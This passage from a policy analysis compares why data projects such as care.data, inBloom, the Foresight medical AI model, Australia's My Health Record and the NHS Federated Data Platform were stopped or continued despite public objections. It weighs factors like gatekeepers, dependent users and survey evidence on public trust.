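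Doctors' representatives warned in *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research* (Digital Health News, 2025) that changing the purpose without asking patients could damage trust. However, BMA and college members sat on a group that reviewed the three studies' consent procedures and was satisfied with them. medConfidential (2026) claimed that Wes Streeting, then health secretary, could now reuse every patient's GP data however he wished. In fact, the Directions cover only people who have joined a study. But the government had collected the data on a promise to use it only for Covid, and a minister was able to change that promise by legal order without the agreement of the GPs who had supplied the records.

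The Directions do not apply to Foresight because its 57 million patients never consented to a study. A version built for general use therefore still has no legal route to the GP data.

### A preprint without results

In August 2026 the researchers posted a preprint on the national model. According to a passage reprinted by medConfidential, before the pause the team had trained several versions, including one on the full training dataset, generated predictions of Covid's direct and indirect effects, and calculated overall measures of performance. The team had not yet requested the export of these outputs, and nothing can leave the environment until staff have checked it. medConfidential reports that the preprint therefore contains no outputs.

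Figures on the national model's performance exist, or did, but whether it worked is "unknown". medConfidential reasonably asks what NHS England meant when it wrote that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits". The group also asks why the team never sought the Advisory Group for Data's permission to resume, which would have been the obvious way to get the results out. The researchers' own choices, as well as the GPs, may be part of the reason the project has been paused for so long.

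Results from similar models give some reason to expect that Foresight would have predicted reasonably well. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) describes a family of models trained on the records of 118 million American patients. They generally matched or beat models built for a single task, and improved predictably with more data and computing power. But the paper also cites a survey of more than 80 such models, which found that many had been tested on tasks that might not translate into better care.

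The GPs' committee had no formal power to stop Foresight. NHS England already had the data and a legal order to collect more, so a refusal by GPs would have changed nothing in the short run. NHS England paused the project anyway, possibly because it needed GPs' cooperation elsewhere. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* noted that it had written to practices only the month before about opening another research platform, OpenSAFELY, to work beyond Covid. Nothing suggests that NHS England would have paused Foresight if the committee had not spoken up, so this counts as a refusal by gatekeepers, though the pause could end.

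### How far it resembles frontier AI

Of these cases, Foresight comes closest to the training of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Both are trained to predict the next item in a sequence, and both cause trouble because developers take data that people provided for one reason and use it to train a system whose uses nobody can list in advance. A hospital can tell patients that an app will detect kidney injury, but it is much harder to ask them to agree to a general model, which is appealing because it can answer questions nobody has asked yet.

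Foresight was very different from a frontier model, though. It had 243 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's, and could produce only medical codes. NHS England held the data, the computers and the model, so it could halt the project by closing the researchers' access. A company that trains a frontier model usually holds its own copies of data gathered from many sources, and no single body can cut off its access.

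## Two health data systems that continued despite objections

Objections about consent, secrecy and company access preceded the end of care.data and inBloom and the pause of Foresight. Two national health systems met the same objections and are still running, so the objections explain little about why the other projects stopped. In 2018 Australia began creating an online health record for everyone who did not refuse one, and about one person in ten refused. In 2026 two committees of British MPs urged ministers to drop the American company Palantir from the Federated Data Platform, which connects NHS hospitals' data.

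### How Australia made its health record opt-out

Australia's My Health Record is an online summary of a patient's medical information, such as test results, medicines and hospital discharge notes. Patients can open it, as can the doctors, pharmacists and hospitals treating them. It began in July 2012 as an opt-in scheme, and about 6.1 million people had joined by 2018, according to Government Career's *My Health opt-out counted*. Roughly three in four patients still had no record, so doctors gained little from checking the system. The government decided to create a record for everyone eligible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, unless they opted out during a window that opened in July 2018. Tim Kelsey, who had led care.data at NHS England, was by then chief executive of the Australian Digital Health Agency, which runs the system.

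Health and privacy groups criticized the system's security and the access it gave to outsiders, particularly the police. The law let the agency release records to investigators without a judge's order, and people who cancelled a record could not have its contents erased. About 900,000 people had opted out by mid-September, and about 1.1 million by October.

The government then extended the deadline to January 31, 2019. By that date, 2,517,921 of the 25,459,544 eligible people (9.9 percent) had opted out, according to iTnews' *Millions opt-out of My Health Record*. SBS's *My Health opt-outs jump to 2.5 million* reported that about 1.4 million of them did so during the three-month extension.

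According to The New Daily (2019), officials told senators that this figure was in line with expectations, because the health minister had been looking for 90 percent participation. McDonald (2019), in *Nice set of numbers turns sour*, wrote that the agency had quietly released the figure a couple of hours before the hearing. The figure was more than four times the 2.2 percent recorded for care.data, yet the Australian system went ahead.

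### What the government conceded and what it refused

Parliament amended the law on November 26, 2018, and the changes took effect two weeks later. The Australian Government (2020) lists them in its reply to a Senate inquiry. The main ones answered the critics directly:

- Police and most other government bodies need an order from a judicial officer to see a record.
- Anyone can permanently delete their record, including the backups, at any time.
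- Insurers and employers may not ask for information from a record, on pain of a fine of up to $1,575,000 or five years in prison.
- Parents can no longer open the record of a child aged 14 or over unless the child permits it.
- No government can privatize or commercialize the system under the existing law.

The Senate committee went further and proposed that every record start out locked with an access code, which patients could remove. The government refused because a clinician would not be able to open the record of a patient who had forgotten the code or was not in the room. For example, a GP who receives a specialist's letter about a new drug may want to check for interactions before the patient's next visit.

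That is a reasonable clinical argument, but the refusal also kept most records open. According to the agency's July 2026 figures, about 72,000 people, or 0.3 percent of those with a record, have set advanced access controls. Few people change a default, so locking every record at the start would probably have left millions locked.

The government requires a person's consent before anyone uses their identifiable data for research. The committee had asked it to tighten the ban on commercial use, but it did not. The rules exclude uses that are solely commercial and unrelated to health, so a company can still benefit from approved research.

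The concessions therefore limited what outsiders could do with the records and let people who wanted to leave do so more completely. They did little to weaken the system, because the agency never needed police access or old backups to make the record useful to doctors. The government rejected the change that would have made records harder for clinicians to open.

The new law may have reassured some people, but others kept opting out. More people opted out in the three months when Parliament debated and passed the law than in all the months before. Some of them may have learned about the system only from the argument over the law, and no published count separates people who opted out before the law passed from those who did so after.

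### From empty records to routine use

Fewer than half of the records held any data in 2019, according to FST, but 19.4 million did by 2020. Refusals also leveled off. SBS reported later in 2019 that 23,528 people had cancelled their records since February 22 and 22,129 had opted back in.

The Australian Digital Health Agency (2026) counted 25.16 million records in July 2026. It also reported that 546,000 people who had once opted out or cancelled had since registered. About 2.8 million people had opted out or cancelled by February 2019, so at most a fifth of that group has returned.

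Use varies widely by type of provider:

| Provider | Registered | Have used the system |
|---|---|---|
| GPs | 99% | 99% |
| Pharmacies | 99% | 99% |
| Public hospitals | 97% | 95% |
| Specialists | 76% | 45% |
| Aged care | 57% | 21% |

A clinic that opened a single record would count as having used My Health Record. Growth in clinicians' views of reports is a better sign of routine use. Between May 2023 and August 2026, their views of imaging reports rose by 866 percent and their views of pathology reports by 642 percent, according to the Australian Digital Health Agency's *My Health Record use surges as Agency improves access for clinicians* (2026). The announcement gives no starting numbers, and the agency concedes that clinicians still struggle to find relevant information quickly.

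Since July 1, 2026, the government has also required pathology and imaging providers to upload their written reports to My Health Record by default, rather than relying on them to do so voluntarily, according to The Medical Republic's *Clinicians swarm My Health Record for clinical reports*. Pulse+IT's *My Health Record* reported that providers surveyed beforehand questioned whether they were ready, and that the 2026–27 federal budget set aside almost $600 million to operate and improve the system.

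All of this measures activity, so it shows that clinicians look at the records, which no one could say of care.data, but not whether patients are healthier as a result.

### What the Federated Data Platform connects

To schedule an operation, an English hospital may have to check one computer system for what the patient needs and another for a free operating theater. The Federated Data Platform connects to such systems and displays their contents together. Powell (2026) explains in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, a briefing for MPs, that the platform does not copy everything into one central database. Hospitals use it to manage waiting lists, operating theaters, beds, discharges and cancer care.

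Each NHS trust and each integrated care board (ICB, the body that plans and pays for health services in one area) has its own version of the platform and is the data controller for it. NHS England controls a separate national version, which it uses for planning and for vaccination programs. Palantir and its partners are data processors, as DeepMind was for the Royal Free. Unlike care.data, the platform mostly helps hospitals use information they already hold to treat their own patients.

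NHS England awarded the contract in November 2023 to a consortium of Palantir, Accenture, PwC, Carnall Farrar and NECS. According to NHS England's *Contract explainer*, the contract provides funding for up to 240 NHS organizations over seven years. Most reports value it at up to £330 million, though Computer Weekly gives £360 million over five years, rising to £480 million if extended.

The contract started in March 2024 with a first term of three years. It would end in March 2027 unless the government extended it, which it could do first by two years and then twice by one year. The "break clause" that politicians and journalists often refer to is just the end of this first term. The government had to give Palantir 90 days' notice if it did not want to continue, so it had to decide by December 2026.

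### Why the objections concern the supplier

The campaign group Foxglove has opposed Palantir's work for the NHS since it began in 2020, when the company helped build a national store of Covid data. According to Hegarty (2026), in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, Foxglove objects because Palantir has supported American immigration enforcement and the Israeli military in Gaza, and because its founder and chair, Peter Thiel, has said he does not believe that freedom and democracy are compatible. Hegarty also accuses the company of trying to make itself impossible to replace. UK Parliament's *Palantir and the NHS* (2026), a motion signed by 60 MPs, criticizes the secrecy around the contract award and cites reports that the Labour politician Peter Mandelson helped Palantir win government work.

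Hardly any of these objections are to connecting hospital data. At a hearing of the House of Commons Health Committee on June 16, 2026, its chair, Layla Moran, told the minister, "The problem here is the supplier." Sir Nigel Shadbolt, who chairs the Open Data Institute, said he did not think anyone could reasonably oppose the idea of such a platform. On June 3, the Commons science committee had also called the government's reliance on Palantir an "unacceptable point of weakness" and wanted ministers to let the contract end. In *MPs' warning over Palantir's NHS contract welcomed* (2026), Doctors' Association UK asked for a replacement built in-house or by a UK-owned company, which an opponent of the data use itself would not have done.

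Greater Manchester's ICB declined to use the national platform because it had already built its own, which links GP and social care records as well as hospital data. Matt Hennessy, its chief data and analytics officer, told MPs that his team had worked for a long time to earn a social license to include GP records, and that it honors patients' opt-outs. The Manchester system therefore uses more sensitive data than Palantir's, apparently with less opposition. However, Hennessy was describing his own organization's work, and a regional system gets less national press attention than Palantir.

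Preet Kaur Gill, then the responsible minister, replied that the NHS could not choose suppliers on "political preference or opinion" and had to consider capability, value for money and compliance with the law. She argued that ownership of the company matters less than control of the information, because NHS England decides who sees the data. A revelation two weeks earlier had already weakened that argument.

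### Access that the documents did not disclose

Before the national version of the platform can use patients' data, NHS England brings some of it, still identifiable, into an area called the National Data Integration Tenant and removes the identifying details there. The area holds a small number of datasets, including some on cancer waiting times. NHS England's data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks of a use of data and the safeguards, stated that only NHS staff could see identifiable records in that area. The Information Commissioner's Office and the office of the National Data Guardian, Dr. Nicola Byrne, had reviewed the assessment.

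In spring 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that outside contractors had access too. The National Data Guardian (2026) said on June 3 that she had not known. NHS England admitted the error and apologized in its *Response to the National Data Guardian's request for clarification*. It said three Palantir engineers had administrative access so they could keep the system running around the clock. Another 33 engineers from various suppliers had narrower access to particular projects as of June 15. NHS England said the engineers did not routinely look at patient data, managers rechecked administrative access every three months, and an NHS England team audited everyone's activity each month.

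The word "hid" in *NHS England admits it hid Palantir's access to patient data* (Stan, 2026) is stronger than the admission supports. NHS England admitted that a document was inaccurate, and one of its directors told MPs that its website had described supplier access correctly since January 2024. Suppliers' engineers often need access to the systems they maintain, and there is no evidence that anyone misused a record.

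But the error mattered because patients and reviewers outside NHS England have little besides such documents to rely on. Byrne said in July that she could not independently verify whether the access was necessary, and that the episode showed how quickly people lose confidence when they are surprised by who can see their data. NHS England audits its own platform, so nobody outside it has confirmed the reassurances about the logs either.

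### Opt-outs that do not reach the platform

James Frith, who succeeded Gill, told MPs in a letter dated August 21 that about 60,000 more people had registered a national data opt-out over the previous four months. About 20,000 had done so when NHS England announced the platform in 2023. Frith attributed the increase to media interest and separately raised the concern that mistrust of Palantir could make people less willing to share data. Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients*, goes further and reports the letter as an admission that mistrust caused the rise. The two explanations are hard to separate because much of the media interest was in Palantir.

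Sixty thousand people are about 0.1 percent of England's population, and they add less than 2 percent to the 3.6 million who had already opted out by late 2024. Australia's opt-out rate was nearly a hundred times that 0.1 percent.

These opt-outs also have no effect on the platform. Byrne explained in a June statement that the national opt-out covers research and planning, while the NHS was using the platform only to support care. She removed the passage in July because it was outside the scope of her statement and possibly confusing, but she did not say it was wrong. Someone who opted out to keep Palantir away from their hospital record has therefore taken the record out of medical research, and Palantir's software may still process it. That makes Frith's worry about the government's ten-year health plan reasonable, since the plan depends on people sharing data. Mistrust of one supplier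 can damage unrelated projects while the disputed contract continues.

### Does the platform help patients?

According to Westminster Brief's *Palantir*, a minister told the House of Lords on June 29, 2026, that the platform had helped hospitals treat more than 100,000 extra patients, supported nearly 94,000 through cancer care, and let hospitals remove hundreds of thousands from waiting lists. In April, another minister had put the possible benefit at £2.4 billion over time.

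The waiting-list figure is the easiest to misread. Hennessy told the MPs that software can quickly find people on a waiting list who have died, already had treatment or no longer need it. Removing them makes the list shorter and more accurate, but does not necessarily mean the people left on it see a doctor any sooner.

A hospital that does more operations after adopting the platform may have done so anyway. Martin Wrigley, an MP critical of Palantir, pointed out that one much-praised trust was comparing itself with the period just after the pandemic, when hospitals were still recovering. Foxglove countered that a third of trusts using the tools were doing fewer operations than before, but an aging building or a shortage of anesthetists could also explain that drop.

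The most informative dispute is over Optica, a tool on the platform that helps staff discharge patients who are ready to leave. The Health Foundation, a research charity, found "no noticeable improvement" in discharges associated with it. *NHS data counters claims* (Koopman, 2026) describes the internal analysis that NHS England produced in response. In that analysis, days of delay among long-stay patients fell by 14.1 to 14.9 percent at trusts using Optica and rose by 2.9 to 3.5 percent at trusts without it. For patients whom staff managed directly through Optica, the fall was 28 percent.

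Both findings could be correct. NHS England objects that the charity counted many short stays, which the tool is not mainly meant to shorten. If long-stay patients were a tenth of the cases in an analysis, a 15 percent improvement among them would change the overall figure by only 1.5 percent, which is easy to miss. NHS England's analysis is better than a simple before-and-after count because it includes a comparison with other trusts. However, trusts that adopted Optica may also have been trying harder to improve discharges in other ways, and staff may have chosen suitable patients for it. Either would inflate the 28 percent. NHS England has not published the analysis, so outsiders cannot check for these effects.

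Take-up is better documented. By the end of March 2026, NHS England counted 117 of the 134 acute hospital trusts (87 percent) as benefiting from the platform. By June, 139 trusts of all kinds were using it, about two-thirds of the 205 that MPs counted, including mental health and community services. These numbers are weaker evidence that hospitals want the platform than officials took them to be, because national guidance in October 2025 said trusts "should" adopt it, and officials only later clarified that trusts with better tools could keep them.

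Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health policy think tank, summed up the evidence for the MPs: "I don't think we know yet." NHS England had commissioned an independent evaluation from Imperial College London only that February, and the final report is due in 2029.

### The decision to extend

In July the health committee joined the science committee in asking the government to end the contract, though neither can compel ministers to do so. The health committee cited "serious mistrust" that could deter patients from sharing data, according to Health Tech World's *MPs urge health minister to drop Palantir data platform* (2026). On November 6 Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir's NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that an official review had found that replacing Palantir within four months would be too disruptive.

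Frith announced the decision on November 16. The contract will run to March 2029, and the government will begin seeking a new supplier in the second half of 2027, a process expected to take 18 months. He called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and said the new tender would emphasize open standards (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). He did not say whether Palantir could bid. Palantir welcomed the decision, and Foxglove claimed partial credit for the end date.

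An 18-month process starting in July 2027 would finish in January 2029, leaving about two months to move every hospital to a new system. If it started in December 2027, it would finish after the contract had ended. Rob Thompson, the NHS's chief technology officer, had told MPs that replacing a supplier typically takes one to three years. Another short extension is quite possible, and the contract allows for it.

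### Why neither system stopped

The official reason for keeping Palantir was the disruption that switching suppliers would cause. Hospitals were using the platform to run operating theaters and cancer clinics, and NHS England was using it for vaccinations. Thompson said improvements to the platform would have to stop during a change of supplier while the new one caught up. Closing care.data, by contrast, took no services away from hospitals because it had never provided any.

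Hennessy agreed with Moran that the hospitals most at risk of being locked in to Palantir's software are those that had very little before, which are also the ones that gain most. By contrast, Greater Manchester's ICB had built its system from separate parts and could replace one without losing the rest. Hennessy also told MPs that recent cuts had removed many of the NHS data staff who could have run an alternative, which leaves hospitals relying more on the supplier's engineers. NHS England's one real protection is that it owns the common data model, the agreed way of describing patients, beds and appointments. A new supplier could start from that, though perhaps not from the tools that staff have built inside Palantir's software.

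Ministers made switching harder by waiting. They had known since 2023 when the first term would end, and in June Ben Coleman, an MP on the health committee, urged officials to decide by the summer so that competitors could prepare. They kept to their plan of reviewing the contract until the autumn, when only four months remained. Hegarty (2026), in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract*, argues that the short time left was not a real obstacle, because the contract obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after it ends. If so, ministers could have ended the contract and kept the service running while they looked for a replacement. Because they would still have paid Palantir for a while, the practical difference from the extension may be smaller than either side suggests, and is mainly that Palantir would have known it was leaving.

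Australia's record survived for different reasons at first. In early 2019 most records were empty, so few clinics can have depended on them, and the legal concessions had removed the most alarming possibilities. The agency also created records from the list of people eligible for Medicare, without needing doctors to send anything. A person who opted out removed only their own record, and a doctor who ignored the system could not stop others from using it. Dependence came later, as pharmacies, laboratories and hospitals filled the records, and the upload requirement has now made it harder for these providers to stop taking part.

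Similarly, any trust can decline to use the English platform without loss to the others, because each has its own version. inBloom's members could also leave one at a time, but they were going to share the bill, so New York's departure made the project unworkable for the rest. NHS England pays for the platform centrally, so a hospital that declines to use it does not raise anyone else's costs. Only the ministers deciding whether to extend the contract could have ended the platform for the whole country.

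The main exception is GP data, which the platform largely lacks. GPs' representatives have already helped stop two national collections. According to an MP at the June hearing, officials had advised the previous health secretary that Palantir's public profile would make it harder to persuade local areas to include GP records. So far, mistrust of the company seems to have limited the platform most in its access to GP data.

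## Which factors separated the projects that stopped from those that continued

Because projects that stopped and projects that continued met many of the same objections, a factor can explain the difference only if it was present where projects stopped and absent, or weaker, where they continued. Seven factors recur in these cases:

- *Unannounced transfer.* Data leaves the setting where people gave it, and nobody tells them.
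- *Commercial gain.* People can see a company profiting from the data.
- *Broken promise.* Those in charge break a promise, or one of their statements turns out to be false.
- *Weak opt-out.* Objecting is difficult, or the objection has no effect.
- *Gatekeepers.* People or bodies outside the project's management can refuse the cooperation it needs.
- *Unproven benefit.* The people whose data the project uses have seen no clear benefit, or can expect it only in the distant future.
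- *No dependent users.* Nobody's daily work relies on the system yet.

### Seven projects compared

The ratings in the table describe each project at the point when its outcome was largely settled: the closure of care.data in 2016, the regulator's ruling on Streams in 2017, the end of My Health Record's opt-out window in January 2019, and the extension of the Federated Data Platform's contract in November 2026. "Partly" means that the factor applied to only some of the people or uses involved, or that its presence is disputed.

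| | care.data | GPDPR | inBloom | Foresight | Streams | My Health Record | Federated Data Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outcome** | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Paused | Changed and continued | Changed and continued | Continued |
| **Lawful?** | In part | Untested | Yes | No public finding | No | Yes, by statute | No public finding |
| **Shown to work?** | Unknown | Unknown | Ran, benefit unknown | Unknown | Fewer missed cases | In use, benefit unknown | In use, benefit disputed |
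| Unannounced transfer | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Commercial gain | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Broken promise | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Weak opt-out | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Gatekeepers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Unproven benefit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
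| No dependent users | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Several of these ratings are judgment calls. inBloom gets a "yes" for a weak opt-out because states and districts, not parents, decided what to upload. Streams gets a "partly" for a broken promise because the app moved to Google a year after the ruling. English GPs count as gatekeepers for care.data, even though the law required them to take part, because collecting data from every practice each month would have been very hard if GPs had organized against it. For Foresight, GPs get a "partly" as gatekeepers because NHS England already held the records and could have continued without them.

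Lawfulness does not separate the projects that stopped from those that continued. Streams continued after the regulator found that the Royal Free had broken data protection law. A judge upheld inBloom's New York contract weeks before the legislature banned the arrangement. Evidence of success separates the two groups to some extent, since nobody had shown that any of the four stopped projects worked. But three of the four never reached their intended users, so there was no chance to show that they worked.

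### Why people objected, and why it mattered

Unannounced transfer, commercial gain, broken promises, weak opt-outs and unproven benefits all give people reasons to object, but they are much less useful for predicting whether a project will stop. If a "yes" counts as one and a "partly" as a half, Streams and the Federated Data Platform each score four out of five on these factors. GPDPR scores three and Foresight three and a half, yet both stopped. My Health Record, the only project with a low score (one and a half), had the most opt-outs.

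Unproven benefit looks like an exception, because it is marked "yes" for every project that stopped and "partly" for every one that continued. But its effect is hard to separate from that of having no dependent users, since a system can hardly prove its benefit before anyone uses it.

Gatekeepers and dependent users better explain whether objections stopped a project. All four projects that stopped faced gatekeepers and had no dependent users, if Foresight's partial rating counts. None of the three that continued met both conditions. My Health Record had few dependent users in early 2019, but no doctor could block it for anyone else. Hospitals could decline to join the Federated Data Platform, but many others were already using it to run operating theaters.

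Hospital data in England is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison. The national hospital files survived the 2014 scandal over data releases, while care.data, under the same agency, did not. The hospital files had no gatekeepers like the GPs, but many organizations were also already using them.

A gatekeeper can turn scattered unease into a single decision. Millions of mildly uncomfortable patients are unlikely to do anything, but one committee of doctors that shares their discomfort can write a letter that an official has to answer. Dependent users make a project harder to stop because they would lose something they rely on and would object.

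*Conceptualising social licence to operate* (Stuart, Bond and colleagues, 2023) draws the same distinction for industrial projects. It reviews 37 earlier accounts and models how a person comes to accept or reject a project. The person then weighs the likely drawbacks of expressing that judgment against the chance of changing anything, and either acts or stays quiet. A project can therefore continue without acceptance if its opponents are weak or afraid. It can also stop despite acceptance if prices fall or someone else objects. The model comes from a literature review, so it organizes the evidence without testing it.

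Stuart and colleagues also cite research that suggests a rival explanation for the role of dependent users. It describes industry phase effects, in which people are more likely to reject a project before it has approval, because saying no is easier then and might work. If so, care.data and GPDPR may have been vulnerable simply because they had not started. Projects that have started usually have dependent users too, but inBloom's database was already running when its members left, and they could leave easily because they still had their old systems. This favors dependence as the explanation, though one case can't settle the question.

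Objections may also cause a project's lack of users. care.data had no users in 2016 partly because GPs had resisted it since 2013. Still, in 2013, before the resistance began, nobody would have lost a working service if the program had been dropped.

### What surveys show about the reasons for objecting

Most of the independent evidence concerns why people object. The most detailed source is *The One-Way Mirror* (2016), an Ipsos MORI study of commercial access to health data, commissioned by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity. Researchers held 16 workshops with 246 people, including GPs, hospital doctors and patients with long-term conditions. They then interviewed 2,017 adults across Great Britain in their homes in late 2015, when care.data was suspended but not yet closed.

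The workshops discussed six examples, ranging from checking a blood pressure drug for side effects to setting insurance premiums. Participants applied four tests, always in the same order:

1. Why does someone want the data, and will the public benefit?
2. Who wants it, and can people trust that organization to act in the public interest?
3. What kind of data is it, and could it identify anyone?
4. How will the organization keep it safe?

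A project that failed the test of purpose stayed rejected however well it did on the other tests. Unproven benefit is therefore a more serious problem than most accounts of these cases suggest. This also helps explain why safeguards did so little to help care.data, whose stated aims mixed medical research with economic growth.

The survey results are consistent with this. Commercial access to health data for research was supported by 54 percent of respondents and opposed by 26 percent. Support was 68 percent among people who thought their data had value to society and 26 percent among those who did not. This correlation may exist because people who already trust the health service answer both questions favorably. Rather than lose the research, 61 percent preferred to let companies have the data.

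An Ipsos MORI experiment also bears on commercial gain. Interviewers described a safety check that used records without names to study an approved drug, and told respondents at random that either a public regulator or the drug company was running it. On a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (completely acceptable), the regulator averaged 3.65 and the company 3.55, a difference that was not statistically significant. But only 26 percent supported giving anonymized records to insurers to help them set prices, and 37 percent supported their use in marketing health products. The questions were worded differently, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the purpose matters more to people than whether a company profits. Workshop participants also strongly opposed companies passing data on, because they thought each new holder would make further profit and increase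 the risk of a leak.

On this evidence, "commercial gain" is too broad a factor. A company that helps to find dangerous drugs may provoke little opposition, while a not-for-profit body working for insurers can cause a scandal, as the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries did in 2014. Palantir doesn't fit the broad factor or a narrower version of it well, because its critics object mainly to its politics and its other customers.

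The workshops also help explain why unannounced transfer upsets people. Participants expected companies to exploit whatever they learned from online shopping, but expected information they gave a doctor to be used for their care and perhaps some basic statistics. Commercial use of health records mixes these two settings, and participants did not know whether to behave as wary customers or as helpful citizens. Only 16 percent of survey respondents said they knew a great deal or a fair amount about how companies use health data.

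Telling people about these uses seems to increase support. People who knew more about them were about ten percentage points more likely to support commercial access, though they also tended to be better educated. Workshop participants usually began by demanding consent for everything, but softened when they came across projects they wanted that could not practically ask everyone. In the survey, which included no such discussion, more than half of respondents wanted to be asked even if some research could not then happen. However, the best-informed critics of care.data were its strongest opponents. This is probably because the GPs and campaigners had learned about particular faults in the program, such as an opt-out that did not work, which is different from learning how research uses data in general.

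A second experiment in the survey compared safeguards. Agreement with sharing data with companies was 49 percent when the question mentioned no safeguard and between 56 and 64 percent when it mentioned one. The type of safeguard made little difference. If people respond to the mere presence of a safeguard, an organization can win their agreement with one that does not work. HSCIC's opt-outs, for example, did not work for two years. The experiment did not test how people react when they find out that a safeguard does not work. Stuart and colleagues report from earlier studies that bad news affects people's judgments more than good news, and can do so even when it comes from a source they distrust. Those findings support the broken-promise factor only indirectly.

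### A wider review, and the gap between opinion and action

*Giving something back* (Stockdale, Cassell and Ford, 2019) reviewed 20 British and Irish studies of public views on using patient data for research. Ten were qualitative, seven were surveys and three combined both methods. In four surveys, between 69 and 83 percent of people were willing to share their records with researchers, though people rarely gave this support without conditions. Those who distrusted an organization doubted its ability to keep data secure or suspected its motives.

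Doubts about competence did not necessarily lead people to refuse. In one West London survey, 71 percent of respondents doubted that the NHS could guarantee the security of electronic records, but more than half of the doubters still supported a national system. Suspicion of motives was harder to overcome, and many of the studies found that people would not accept their data being used for purely private interests. A data breach may therefore damage a project less than the discovery that it serves someone else's purposes, although the review did not compare the two directly.

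The review is not fully independent of the other evidence. It includes *The One-Way Mirror*, which Stockdale and colleagues scored three out of six for quality, the joint lowest of the studies they kept. Another of the 20 studies analyzed 3,537 tweets about care.data. The reviewers searched for papers in 2016, so they could not cover opinions on newer uses of records such as training AI models.

Studies differ on how well people accept opt-outs. About half of the public supported an opt-out for the national cancer registry, which collects details of cancer cases across England. Participants in other studies called opt-outs unethical or doubted that patients would understand them. The cancer registry has continued, although two surveys found that about four in five people had never heard of it.

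The largest weakness of all these surveys as predictors is that they record opinions rather than actions. In the 2015 interviews, 17 percent of adults said that companies should not have health data for research under any circumstances. Four months later, 2.2 percent of patients in England had a type 2 objection on record. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the interviews covered British adults, the objections covered English patients of all ages, and a type 2 objection did not apply to every use. Even so, only a small fraction of the firmest opponents seem to have registered an objection. Most people who object to a project will never do anything that its managers would notice, which is why gatekeepers matter so much.

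### Evidence from mining

Mining researchers have done more statistical modelling of acceptance than health data researchers have. In *The paths to social licence to operate*, Moffat and Zhang (2014) surveyed residents of an Australian mining region more than once and used path analysis, a set of linked regressions that estimates how far one factor acts through another. Residents accepted the mine more readily if they trusted the company. Their trust depended on the quality of their contact with its staff, how fairly they thought it treated them, and how much the mine harmed local services such as housing and medical care.

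According to Stuart and colleagues, the same study found that fair procedure mattered more to residents than the effects on local services. Applied to data projects, this suggests that officials gain more by involving people in decisions early than by reducing the risk of a leak. Parents who objected to inBloom complained mainly that nobody had asked them, and the officials running GPDPR ignored advice to approach GPs first.

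*Understanding the social licence to operate of mining at the national scale*, a later study by Zhang, Moffat and colleagues, examined whether people in Australia, China and Chile trust the mining industry more when they think it shares the benefits fairly, treats the public fairly and operates under rules they have confidence in. Fair sharing of benefits is close to the unproven-benefit factor, and confidence in the rules is what HSCIC lost when it had no code of practice to show MPs.

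Path analysis requires the researcher to assume which way the influence runs, but residents who already like a mine may remember their dealings with its staff more kindly. Repeated surveys reduce this problem but don't remove it. More importantly, the model explains how residents answer questions about acceptance, not whether a mine stays open. Like the health surveys, it can test people's reasons for objecting but not the role of gatekeepers or dependent users.

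*How do natural resource dependent firms gain and lose a social licence?* (Dumbrell, Adamson and colleagues, 2021) is the only one of these studies that examines outcomes across many projects. It covers 47 published cases from 25 countries in industries such as mining, energy and farming. Its method, qualitative comparative analysis, identifies which conditions are necessary or sufficient for an outcome instead of averaging across cases. A condition is *necessary* if it is present whenever the outcome occurs, and *sufficient* if the outcome occurs whenever it is present. By these definitions, a lack of dependent users was necessary but not sufficient for the data projects in the table to stop, because My Health Record lacked them and continued.

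Dumbrell and colleagues tested ten conditions, including economic benefits, consultation, environmental damage, media coverage and protest. None was necessary to gain or lose a social license. But they found a combination that reliably went with keeping one: economic benefits for people outside the firm, adequate consultation, little media coverage, few protests, and the absence of well-defined and enforced private property rights.

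Their result is a reason to look for combinations of factors and not to expect any one factor to hold everywhere. It may also support the role of dependent users, since people who earn a living from a mine would lose that income if it closed. But low media coverage and few protests are weak explanations, because they may simply result from people accepting a project. Gatekeepers could also matter less in mining than in data projects, because neighbors can block the road to a mine, but patients have no similar way to stop a file transfer.

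### How much the comparison can support

The seven factors come from the same cases they are supposed to explain, so the fit is bound to look good. With only seven projects, it could also arise by luck. If every cell in the factor rows were filled in by coin toss, the chance that at least one factor would match the outcomes exactly would be about 5 percent. Allowing combinations of any two factors, requiring either both or at least one of them, raises the chance to as much as 19 percent. Allowing "partly" as an answer makes it even easier to find a pattern that fits.

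Hindsight also biases the ratings. The Royal Free could have ended its contract with DeepMind at any time, and if it had done so after the ruling, anyone filling in the table would have listed the hospital as a gatekeeper. It gets a "no" because it wanted the app, a judgment that is easy to make now that the app's history is known. A fairer test would have people rate the factors using documents written before each decision, with the names removed and without knowing the outcome.

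The cases are also unusual, because journalists and researchers write about data projects that collapse or cause a scandal. The table omits projects that closed quietly and the many that nobody ever disputed. Five of the seven are British health projects and a sixth is Australian. medConfidential, the BMA and Tim Kelsey were each involved in more than one, so the seven projects provide fewer than seven independent tests. inBloom, the only project outside health, fits the pattern, but one case can't show that the pattern holds for other kinds of data.

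### Predictions that could fail

A list of factors is more useful if it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Three of these predictions concern projects whose outcomes are not yet known, and a survey could test the fourth.

1. **Foresight will stay paused while GPs object.** NHS England will not let researchers resume training a general model on the GP records of people who have not consented before the end of 2027, unless the BMA and the Royal College of General Practitioners have dropped their objections. If training resumes against their opposition, gatekeepers without formal power matter less than the table implies.
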